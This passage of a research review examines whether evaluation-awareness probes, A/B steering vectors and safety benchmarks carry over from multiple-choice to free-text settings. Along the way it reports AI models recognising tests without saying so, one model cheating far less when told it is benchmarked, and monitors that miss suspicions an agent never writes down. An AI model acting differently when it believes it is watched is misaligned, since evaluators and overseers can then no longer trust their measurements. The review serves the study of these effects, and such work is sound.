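The standard probe's results on benchmark tests and casual requests show only that it learned the comparison it was trained on, which it could have done from any consistent difference between the two sets. The rewritten requests are more informative because their subject matter comes from users. A probe that relied on what users tend to ask about should have classed them as ordinary use, but this one classed nearly all of them as tests, at almost the same rate in every layer reported. It classed none of the casual tests, which have no benchmark layout, as tests.

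Devbunova also ruled out length and formal language as explanations. The benchmark questions were originally about twice as long as the chat messages, so Devbunova selected messages of matching length. When the chat messages were rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout, the probe classed almost none of them as tests. Some of the rewritten multiple-choice questions had an answer filled in. Removing these answers raised the share classed as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had reduced the measured effect of layout.

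The 94.5% may not be a mistake, though. Suppose half of all prompts are tests, and that 60% of tests but only 1% of user requests have lettered options. The probability that a prompt with lettered options is a test is then 0.60 / 0.61, or about 98%. Even a model that was very good at recognizing tests would therefore classify the rewritten requests as likely tests, because nothing in them shows that a user originally asked the question. The experiment can't distinguish a probe that detects lettered options from one that detects whether the model has used those options to classify the prompt as a likely test.

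The casual tests have the opposite problem. A dialogue might open with "Did you have a good weekend?", and nobody could tell from that line that it belongs to a test, so the standard probe's score of 0% may be reasonable. Devbunova acknowledges that using only the first line makes this set an approximation.

### What did the paired probe learn?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the difference between a test and ordinary use. But the probe was trained on 80% of the prompts from the four sets and checked on the other 20%. All the user requests, original and rewritten, came from ShareGPT, and none of the tests did, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. Unless both versions of each request stayed on the same side of the split, some of the requests used to check the probe may also have been in its training data in their other form.

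A linear probe could easily recognise the sources. If we picture each of the four sets as a single point in activation space, a flat boundary can divide them into any two groups, including meaningless ones, as long as the points don't all lie in one plane. A good control would be to train a probe to separate benchmark tests and casual requests from the other two sets. If it did as well as the paired probe, the paired probe's accuracy would be little evidence that the model has a concept of being tested.

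Devbunova tested the probes on two new collections of harmful requests used to test safety, AdvBench and HarmBench. Both probes classed all 920 prompts as ordinary use. This result could be reasonable, because a malicious user might send exactly the same requests, so the prompts may contain no sign of a test. But the paired probe classed 100% of the opening lines from MuTual as tests, and those contain no sign of one either. The most likely reason for the difference is that the probe had been trained on MuTual.

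The probe trained on pairs may still detect more than layout. Researchers could check this fairly by training it on MMLU, MuTual and ShareGPT, then testing it on entirely different sources: another exam, another set of conversational tests and messages from another chatbot.

### Other models and other probes

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts with many more models. They first asked the models directly whether a text came from a test. On ordinary chat transcripts, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 and Gemma 2 9B Instruct had 0.676. On Devbunova's prompts, their AUROCs fell to 0.491 and 0.508, no better than guessing. Both models recognised more than 90% of the benchmark tests as tests, but they recognised almost none of the rewritten requests as ordinary use.

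Llama's own answers therefore follow the same pattern as the standard probe. This makes it more plausible that the probe detects a judgement the model makes, but also suggests that the model bases this judgement on layout.

Gemma 3 1B Instruct, one of the smallest models, had the highest AUROC on Devbunova's prompts, at 0.622. Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, which is further below chance (0.5) than 0.622 is above it. The score of 0.622 may therefore reflect quirks of the four sources rather than any ability to recognise a test.

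Nayan and colleagues also tested probes on the same prompts in ten Gemma models. They trained these probes on separate pairs of contrasting prompts, so the probes couldn't have learned Devbunova's sources. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 in each model's best layer, which is some evidence of a signal that persists when the layout changes. But the average across layers was only 0.46 to 0.60, and picking the best of dozens of layers will produce a fairly high score even if most of the variation is noise. The best layer was also inconsistent. In Gemma 3 12B, it was layer 2 for the base version and layer 47 for the chat version.

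An overall AUROC can also be misleading if one layout is more common among tests than among user requests. If 60% of the tests and 40% of the user requests had a benchmark layout, a probe that detected only layout would have an AUROC of 0.60. Calculating the AUROC separately for benchmark and casual prompts would avoid this problem.

Nayan and colleagues present a much stronger result as evidence that the signal doesn't depend on format. They used questions about whether a model is under its developer's oversight, and varied the prompts. Each variation added the same passage to every prompt, such as a request for the answer in a particular data format or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. These additions reduced Gemma 2 9B Instruct's accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, the prompts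 still contained the original text, along with any differences in wording or layout that the probe may have learned. The result shows that the probe still works when text is added, but not that it would still work after a rewrite like Devbunova's.

They also found that models that were better at recognising tests among chat transcripts were no better on Devbunova's prompts (a rank correlation of −0.18) and didn't have stronger probe signals (−0.11). Two studies could therefore both report a model's evaluation awareness while measuring largely unrelated things.

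### Do larger models rely less on layout?

Most of these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may use better clues. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to decide whether a prompt came from a test and explain why. Another language model sorted the explanations by their main reason. The rows don't add up to 100% because some explanations didn't fit these categories.

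| Model | Layout | Artificial-looking details | Recognised a known benchmark | Inferred the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.5% | 52.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 38.5% | 51.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5% | 58.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.5% | 39.0% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.5% | 32.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 28.0% | 32.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

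The larger models inferred the purpose of a prompt more often, but the title overstates the shift away from format. Between Gemma 3 4B and 12B, the share of explanations based on layout fell by only 2 percentage points. The share based on artificial-looking details, such as a city called "Exampleville", fell more. Recognising a known benchmark isn't really an inference about context either, since a model can do it by remembering the question.

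As Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge, the reasons the models gave may not be the ones that determined their answers. For other evidence, they measured how much each token contributed to the decision. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. This fits the idea that the larger model takes more of the prompt into account, but a layout can also be spread over many tokens.

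These probes may have detected either the purpose of a test or its layout, because the experiment didn't vary the two independently. The AUROCs were also erratic, ranging from 0.22 to 0.73 across layers in Phi-3 Medium. The lowest was further from chance (0.5) than the highest, so the strongest signal was in the wrong direction.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable models in *EvalDetectBench*, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their "probes" are questions put to the model about a transcript, not classifiers trained on activations. The twelve models separated tests from real use with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. Many of the tests were long programming or office tasks without lettered options, and the leading models usually recognised these too, so they can't have relied on multiple-choice layout alone.

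One task was to produce a financial spreadsheet, with a note that the final message would be graded. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated this as a clear sign of a test. GPT-5.4 treated the request as practical, reasoning that real work gets reviewed too. The models differed in how they interpreted the prompt's meaning rather than its appearance.

But even a single model's answer can depend on the question. On the same software and office tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered that the text came from a benchmark, but almost never gave measuring a model's performance as the motivation. If the model has one internal signal for "this is a test", its answers don't consistently reflect it.

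Li and colleagues controlled for another superficial clue, the writing style of the model whose replies appear in the transcript. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 seemed the most realistic to every model used as a judge. But when the judges were given only the users' opening requests and wrote their own replies, the requests sent to Opus 4.5 seemed the most test-like. Li and colleagues did not control for answer format, so it is unclear how much of the AUROC comes from layout.

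### Recognising a test and mentioning it

A model may recognise a test when asked but never mention it unprompted. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified fewer tests (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An AI monitor typically reviews another agent's actions and reasoning text, so it can easily miss a suspicion that the agent never writes down.

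If a model writes that it suspects a test, researchers can read this directly instead of working out what a probe has learned. But layout can also prompt such statements, and a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it.

Heidari and colleagues gave six models 1,000 MASK questions and compared the probe's score for each reply with another model's rating, from 0 to 3, of how clearly the reply showed awareness of a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19. This is weak evidence that what models represent and what they write are unrelated, because the correlation could hardly have been high when at least 93.9% of each model's replies were rated 0. If 5% of replies mention a test, even a probe that ranked all of them above all the others would have a correlation of only about 0.38. Every prompt was also a test, so the probe's scores on tests could not be compared with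 its scores on ordinary requests.

Still, in four of the six models, the probe direction did no better than random directions. Adding the direction to the activations did make models mention tests more often. The direction therefore passes the intervention test, one of the five tests of transfer, but does badly on the prediction test.

Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge rates whether internal signs of test awareness are connected to something the model does, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The judge found such a connection in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This measure is more relevant to safety than a probe's AUROC because it links the signal to behaviour. But cheema points out that the published results don't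 make clear how much the model's behaviour changes, or in which direction.

A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 separates layout from purpose more cleanly than most of the probe studies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the earlier Fable 5.1. The rest of the prompt was identical, so layout can't explain the drop.

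The results are tentative and cover a single task. The added line also tells the model that it is being tested, so the experiment can't show whether Fable 5.2 would have worked this out for itself. But researchers could test a probe by adding the same line to both lettered questions and casual requests. If the probe detects more than layout, its score should rise by a similar amount in both.

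## Do steering vectors built from A/B answers change what a model writes?

A steering vector changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. If a vector built from A/B answers also changes the model's free-form text, the two formats must share something inside the network. The best-known method for building such vectors is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in December 2023.

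### How the method works

CAA starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in their last letter. One of the questions tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. This question tests corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. One prompt in the pair ends with the corrigible answer, A, and the other with B. The researchers run both through the model, save the residual stream at the letter, and subtract one from the other. They then average the differences over all N questions:

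v = (1/N) × Σ (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

Here a_i⁺ is the activation at the letter that shows the behaviour in question i, and a_i⁻ is the activation at the other letter.

The activation at a single answer letter could carry information about something as broad as corrigibility because the model has already processed the answer that the letter stands for. The activation may also reflect what the model is about to write, since Llama 2 typically wrote a justification for that answer when Panickssery and colleagues let it continue after a letter.

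To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of v to the residual stream h at one layer, at every position t after the user's prompt:

h_t → h_t + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. The push has to affect only one token when the model answers a lettered question, but for a free-form question the software adds the same vector at every token of the reply.

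### Cancelling out the letter

The two activations in a pair also differ because one comes from an A and the other from a B. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network. Averaging can remove the difference due to the letter only under certain conditions.

A hypothetical model has just two numbers in its activations. The first is +4 when the answer letter is A and −4 when it is B. The second is +1 when the answer is corrigible and −1 when it is the opposite.

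| Corrigible answer | Activation at that letter | Activation at the other letter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (−4, −1) | (8, 2) |
| B | (−4, 1) | (4, −1) | (−8, 2) |

If each letter is the corrigible answer to half the questions, the average difference is (0, 2) and the letter cancels out. If A is the corrigible answer to 75% of them, the average is (4, 2) and the vector mostly represents the letter A. This vector would still do well on a test with the same imbalance, because A would usually be the corrigible answer, but pushing the model towards A wouldn't help in free-form text, where there are no lettered answers to choose from.

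Assigning the letters by coin toss leaves a small imbalance. With 290 questions, as in the corrigibility dataset, the first number in the average would typically be about 0.5 away from zero (8 / √290), a quarter the size of the second number.

Even an exact balance of A and B answers may not be enough to remove letter bias. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, split the letters equally in 40 datasets and still found that steering often worked better towards one letter than the other. The corrigibility vector worked better when the target answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. In several datasets, steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. All these tests used multiple choice, so they don't show how much of the problem would remain without letters.

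### Did the original vectors transfer?

Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on free-form replies by removing the answer options from their questions, except for sycophancy, for which they wrote new questions. The scores for Llama 2 7B Chat don't quite match either of two descriptions of the results. Panickssery and colleagues concluded that CAA "generalizes in all cases", while Hundia and colleagues describe the same experiments as reporting "limited transfer".

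The multiple-choice columns below give the average probability of the target answer. The free-text columns give GPT-4's average rating of 50 replies. The paper describes the scale as 1 to 10, but GPT-4's instructions also allowed 0.

| Behaviour | Letters: vector subtracted | Letters: no vector | Letters: vector added | Text: vector subtracted | Text: no vector | Text: vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
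| Siding with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

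Despite its name, a higher free-text score for survival instinct means that the model is more willing to be switched off.

Five of the seven behaviours moved in the intended direction in free text, both when the vector was added and when it was subtracted. Refusal hardly moved, and siding with other AIs rose either way. These scores used a multiplier of 1, and refusal might respond to a larger one. In an example with a multiplier of 2, the model avoided naming a favourite planet when the researchers added the refusal vector, and chose Earth when they subtracted it.

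A vector's effect on answer letters poorly predicted its effect on written text. Adding the refusal vector rather than subtracting it raised the probability of the refusing letter from 0.42 to 0.89, but had no visible effect on written refusals. Both adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the sycophantic letter, yet the vector moved written replies in the intended direction.

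Some of the free-text changes are also small enough to depend on a few replies. The rise in sycophancy from 0.58 to 1.26 is a total of 34 points across 50 replies, which four or five very sycophantic replies could produce. Subtracting the vector for siding with other AIs was supposed to lower the total but raised it by 16 points, which two unusual replies could produce.

### Fine-tuning on the same questions

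Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the same lettered questions. After they trained it to choose sycophantic answers, its free-text sycophancy score fell from 0.58 to 0.00. They describe this as a failure to generalise from multiple choice to free text, which their steering vector avoided.

But the training hadn't worked on multiple choice either. The fine-tuned model picked the sycophantic answer on only 44% of new two-option questions, so there was little learned sycophancy to carry over.

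When fine-tuning taught a model to choose the right letter, it usually changed the model's written replies too. The model fine-tuned to be corrigible chose the right letter 96% of the time, and its free-text score rose from 2.82 to 6.49, while the steering vector raised the score to 4.70. Fine-tuning raised the free-text score more than the vector did for five of the seven behaviours, so the evidence doesn't show that steering vectors generally transfer to free text better than fine-tuning.

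Refusal is again the exception. Training the model to choose compliant answers cut the probability of the refusing letter from 0.74 to 0.00, but the free-text refusal score fell only from 4.62 to 4.34. This suggests the problem lies in the lettered refusal questions and isn't specific to steering. One of them asks how to plagiarise an essay undetected and offers a tip as an option. The model can choose the letter for that tip without writing any advice itself.

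### A vector that worked only with options

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) gave an example in which removing the answer options seemed to stop a steering vector from working. They added the corrigibility vector to Llama 2 7B Chat and asked the model whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. Given options, the model chose (A) and authorised the change, but once they were removed, it said it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

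Panickssery and colleagues had used the same question, without answer options, as an example of successful steering. In their version, the model with the added vector authorised the change. Both groups used the same model and multiplied the vector by 2. One difference is that Pres and colleagues added an instruction telling the model never to let the user change it.

An opposing instruction can also weaken steering on lettered questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the probability of the corrigible letter from 0.57 to 0.83 without an instruction, but only from 0.53 to 0.59 with an instruction opposing corrigibility. Pres and colleagues used the same instruction in both formats, so the format may still explain the difference between their results. But they show only one randomly sampled reply in each format, and another sample might have differed.

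The same paper's second example shows why one reply is weak evidence, because steering had an effect that the reply didn't show. With the vector for preferring immediate rewards added, the model was asked to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. It wrote that it would prefer the "latter" option, but "immediate" was just as probable at that point, at 0.39. Without the vector, none of the model's ten most likely words expressed a preference for having the car now.

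To measure such shifts, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two replies to each free-form question, one that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. They then calculated how much each vector changed the log-likelihood of these replies, rescaled to make behaviours comparable. A working vector should make matching replies more likely and opposing ones less likely. The table covers the half of each group on which the unsteered model did worst.

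| Vector | Rise for matching replies | Fall for opposing replies |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility added | −0.001 | 0.04 |
| Immediate rewards added | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Hallucination added | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hallucination subtracted | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy added | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The corrigibility vector made opposing replies less likely without making corrigible ones more likely. The vector for immediate rewards made both matching and opposing replies less likely, with a larger effect on the opposing ones. A vector that lowered the probability Llama assigns to all of GPT-4's text could produce part of this pattern.

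The sycophancy result is weak evidence about sycophancy, because the test compared truthful replies with hallucinated ones. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that Llama might never write replies like GPT-4's. Their results show that the effects of A/B vectors vary between behaviours, but not that the vectors stop working in free text.

### Building new vectors from written answers

*Towards Reliable Evaluation* tested existing vectors in a new format, whereas *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (February 2025) built new vectors for each format. For the free-form test, it built them from questions followed by correct or incorrect written responses, rather than by letters. Its results can therefore show whether the same method for building vectors is best in both formats, but not whether a vector built from A/B answers works in free text.

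The study proves that adding the mean difference between paired activations brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This doesn't guarantee the largest change in behaviour.

The ranking of steering methods carries over only partly from lettered answers to free text, and the best method for letters can be far from the best for text. With lettered answers, the mean difference beat the other three methods on all seven behaviours. In free text, it came first on four and second on three, each time behind a method that trains a classifier to separate the two kinds of activation. The largest gap was on corrigibility, where the difference in rating between adding and subtracting the vector was 7.58 for the classifier's vector and only 2.28 for the mean difference, although the mean difference had led with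 lettered answers, with 90% accuracy against 82%.

### A direct test in four models

In *How Far Can You Steer*, Raj (2026) tested steering vectors built from multiple-choice questions on free text in two Llama models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj chose the layer and strength for each behaviour using questions with lettered answers, allowing accuracy on three standard benchmarks to fall by no more than 3 percentage points, and then kept these settings fixed.

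On new lettered questions, the vectors moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The average covers all the settings that Raj selected, including some with stricter or looser limits.

In the free-text test, the models answered 24 questions for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol rated each reply from 0 to 4, without information about which model had written it or whether Raj had steered that model.

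| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

The last two columns split these effects into a directional part and a common part. The directional part is half the difference between the scores with the vector added and with it subtracted, and measures how far the score follows the intended direction. The common part is the average change from the unsteered score across adding and subtracting. The split is approximate because Raj could choose different strengths for adding and subtracting.

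Only sycophancy clearly rose when its vector was added and fell when it was subtracted. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it didn't increase them. Hallucination rose by the same amount whether its vector was added or subtracted, so the vector's sign made no difference.

One plausible explanation for the hallucination is that steering made the models less capable overall. The steered models also got worse at predicting ordinary text, and their accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 percentage points, although most of the individual drops could have been chance. A less capable model may make up more information whichever way it is steered. Raj tested random vectors only on lettered questions. Testing them in free text would show whether steering with any vector of this size increases hallucination.

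The hallucination vectors transferred to new questions in the same two-option format. On TruthfulQA, they moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. This makes it less likely that the vectors encode only the subjects of their training questions.

For sycophancy, however, vectors also had less effect when the questions changed subject but kept their lettered options. Raj built separate vectors from questions about politics and about language-technology research, then tested each on the other subject. Vectors that clearly worked on their own subject typically had a little under half as much effect on the other. A smaller effect in free text can therefore come partly from a change in the questions, not just the loss of the options.

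### The separation index d'

Hundia and colleagues tested whether two other findings about steering with answer letters also hold for free-form text. Both findings use the separation index d', which measures how well a steering direction separates activations that show a behaviour from those that don't.

To calculate it, they draw a line through the averages of the two groups and find each activation's position along it. If a is the activation, m the midpoint between the two averages and v the steering vector, the position is:

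κ = 2 × (a − m)·v / ‖v‖²

This puts the average of the group with the behaviour at +1 and the average of the other group at −1. The index divides the distance between them by their typical spread:

d' = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / sqrt((var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)) / 2)

The distance is always 2 for the activations used to build the vector, so d' is 4 if each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 2 if the standard deviation is 1. If the groups are bell-shaped, a dividing line at zero would put about 2% of activations on the wrong side in the first case and 16% in the second.

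*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared 36 datasets of two-option questions and found that steering was more reliable when the model's activations for the two answers were better separated. Braun also built vectors from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector that works is not necessarily the only direction the model could use for the behaviour.

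### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually find the best layer to steer by trying many. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths, which takes 110 runs for each behaviour and model. They then tested using d' to pick the most promising layers in advance. Steering only at the layer with the highest d' takes five runs, and trying each of the top three takes 15.

They did this for five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. For free text, they built new vectors from replies the models wrote when told to show or avoid a behaviour. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that the shortcut achieved.

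| Where the activations came from | Highest d' | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| The letter of a lettered answer | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a written reply | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

The shortcut largely carried over when the top three layers were tested, but it failed badly in some cases. For example, with activations from the last token before the reply, the best of those three layers gave Llama a hallucination score of 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for the best layer overall.

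Because the free-text vectors were new, this shows that a method for choosing layers works in both formats, not that the A/B vectors transfer. Hundia and colleagues also didn't compare d' with using the same middle layer every time. A fixed layer might have been a strong baseline, since Tan and colleagues had found that the best layer for a given model hardly varied between datasets.

### Recognising individual successes

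Hundia and colleagues also asked whether an answer's position on the line could show if steering had worked on that question. They ran the steered model's finished answer through the unsteered model and calculated κ. A positive κ should mean that the answer shows the behaviour.

They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. With lettered answers, the correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00 for corrigibility, hallucination and preferring immediate rewards. In one case, every answer showed the behaviour, so they reported plain accuracy instead. For sycophancy and survival instinct, which had much lower d' values, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.30.

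In free text, the results were mostly no better than chance. Some scores were perfect, but almost all of these came from cases where every steered reply showed the behaviour, so there were no failures for κ to separate from successes. With only about 30 replies per test, a correlation of up to 0.36 could easily arise by chance, so the tests could have missed a weak relationship, but not one as strong as the relationship with letters.

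This check works on answers the model has already given, which is easier than predicting them. With a lettered answer, κ also comes from the same position as the activations used to build the vector, which may explain much of its success.

The separation values differed greatly between formats. These ranges span the three models' highest d' in any layer, using averages over the reply for free text.

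| Behaviour | Lettered answers | Written replies |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 7.6–10.0 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Corrigibility | 5.0–6.0 | 1.6–3.4 |
| Hallucination | 5.0–6.0 | 1.7–3.1 |
| Sycophancy | 2.0–2.5 | 4.0–6.9 |
| Survival instinct | 1.7–1.9 | 1.2–2.6 |

The d' measured on lettered answers seems to be a poor guide to which behaviours researchers can steer in free text. Based on those values, sycophancy should have been hard to steer and hallucination easy, but Raj's vectors transferred best for sycophancy and not at all for hallucination. Sycophancy was also better separated than hallucination in every model's written replies. The values for letters and written replies aren't strictly comparable, because the written replies came from explicit instructions to show or avoid each behaviour.

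### Why a vector might stop working

One possible cause is a mismatch in token position. An A/B vector comes from the point where the model has just chosen an answer, but the software adds it throughout a reply, including at commas and in the middle of words. Hundia and colleagues found that such a mismatch can matter even when there are no answer letters. The direction they took from the last token before the reply had very high d' values, up to 29.3, but didn't reliably show whether the finished reply had the behaviour. However, Raj's sycophancy vectors had the same mismatch as the hallucination vectors and still worked, so position alone can't explain which behaviours transfer.

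A model can also change course partway through a longer reply. In one of Raj's examples, a user asks how to avoid paying taxes. With the refusal vector subtracted, Llama 3.1 first says that it can't provide information on that, then gives general tips on reducing a tax bill, so a judge has to weigh the opening refusal against the tips.

Adding the same vector at every token can also gradually damage the text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) steered two larger models towards honesty and compassion in conversations of five to ten rounds. Adding a fixed vector made the models repeat themselves within a reply and from one reply to the next. Two other methods steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a boundary. They caused much less repetition and preserved the intended behaviour.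 The vectors were built from written replies, so lettered answers can't have caused the repetition.

A multiple-choice score can miss this kind of damage, because even a model that could no longer write a sentence would still assign a probability to each letter. In Raj's free-text test, Llama 3.1 failed to end its reply within 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 questions with the refusal vector subtracted and on 5 of 24 with the hallucination vector added. Raj left these questions out of the averages, so the reported scores don't include the worst failures.

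Judges can also misrate text that steering has damaged. When Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma strongly towards corrigibility, it agreed to a change of style and then repeated "What's gonna make it even better?" many times. GPT-4o mini rated this reply +3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5. Hundia and colleagues therefore rejected any steering setting that produced more than a few replies without basic fluency.

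Fluent replies can also be scored wrongly. Without the vector, Gemma said that it had no wants and needed no rewards, a neutral reply that should have scored 0 for preferring immediate rewards. The same judge gave it −5, the score for a clear focus on the long term. With the vector added, Gemma chose the smaller, immediate reward and scored +5. Part of that 10-point change comes from the judge treating a non-answer as a preference.

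A similar problem affected the lettered version. On some of those questions, unsteered Gemma began with "As", probably the start of "As a language model", instead of choosing A or B. Steering made it choose a letter, so some of the improvement in lettered accuracy, from 0.24 to 0.98, came from getting the model to answer at all.

Finally, even vectors built and tested on free text can become less effective on a new writing task. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone, from answers to short general questions. Many worked less well when the model had to write summaries or emails, although a vector for writing in the style of a tweet worked better. The two tests used different judges and scales, which may account for some of the change.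 Still, if a vector built from A/B answers has little effect on free text, the A/B format isn't necessarily the cause.

None of the studies covered here makes the comparison that would best isolate the effect of the letters. Researchers could build one vector from lettered answers and another from written answers to the same questions, scale them to the same size, and add each to the same model while it answers new free-form questions. Adding a random vector of that size would show how much of the change occurs regardless of the vector's direction. For sycophancy, researchers could also test whether the A/B vector acts through the attention heads that carry the user's opinion or changes the reply in some other way.

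## Do safety evaluations reach the same verdict in both formats?

Developers use safety tests to help decide whether to release a model, and many of those tests are multiple choice. If a model looks safe in only one of the two formats, multiple choice or free-form text, at least one result is a poor basis for the decision.

### Fake alignment

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, noticed that popular chat models averaged about 95% on published safety tests with open-ended questions but only 78% on tests with options. The two groups of tests contained different questions, so the team wrote a new set and asked each question in both formats. One question asks the model to insult millennials. In the open-ended version, the model writes a reply and GPT-4 judges whether the reply could do harm. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses between a polite refusal and a string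 of insults.

They tested 14 models on these questions and on 100 ordinary science questions, also in both formats. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Safety, open-ended | Safety, with options | Science, open-ended | Science, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 96% | 95% | 90% |
| Claude | 99% | 85% | 96% | 89% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 100% | 45% | 84% | 66% |
| ChatGLM2 6B | 85% | 17% | 66% | 71% |
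| MOSS | 95% | 11% | 58% | 52% |

All 14 models scored at least 85% on the open-ended safety questions, with an average of 95%. They averaged 51% when the questions came with answer options. On science questions, the average gap between the two formats was about 5 points, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the models could handle multiple choice in general but struggled with it on safety questions.

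Their explanation is mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's safety training covers fewer situations than its abilities do. A model may have learned to write apologetic refusals without learning why a refusal is better than an insult. They call this fake alignment, but the term refers to a misleading test result, not deliberate deception.

The rival explanation is that choosing a safe reply is a different skill from writing one. Wang and colleagues trained two of the models to write the safe replies, and both then scored 100% on the open-ended questions. On the multiple-choice questions, ChatGLM2's score rose only from 17% to 29%, and MOSS's fell from 11% to 7%. This result fits both explanations.

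The science questions were meant to rule out the rival explanation, but the safety questions may have been scored more strictly. A model passed a safety question only if it chose the safe reply in every order of the options, a rule that Wang and colleagues don't mention for the science questions. Suppose a model recognises the safe reply on 40% of two-option questions and picks the first option on the rest. Ordinary scoring would give it about 70%, but the strict rule would give it 40%. A model that always picked the first option would get 0% under the strict rule, even if it had no preference for harmful replies.

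The published scores also allow a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison. Across the 14 models, the multiple-choice safety scores correlate at 0.92 with the multiple-choice science scores, but at only 0.46 with the open-ended safety scores. The second correlation is low partly because the open-ended scores vary little, and stronger models probably do better on both multiple-choice tests for many reasons. Still, the multiple-choice safety test seems to have mostly measured how well a model handles answer options.

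### 220 questions in two formats

GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the strongest models in that experiment, had a gap of only 4 points, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found large gaps in much newer models.

Gringras matched 220 multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions and gave both to five models. Each model answered each version twice, once directly and once through software that gave it the whole question three times and had it combine the three answers. This produced 4,400 records (220 questions × 5 models × 2 formats × 2 ways of answering). Combining answers hardly changed the overall scores, so the table averages over both ways of answering.

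| Test | Questions | With options | Without options | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
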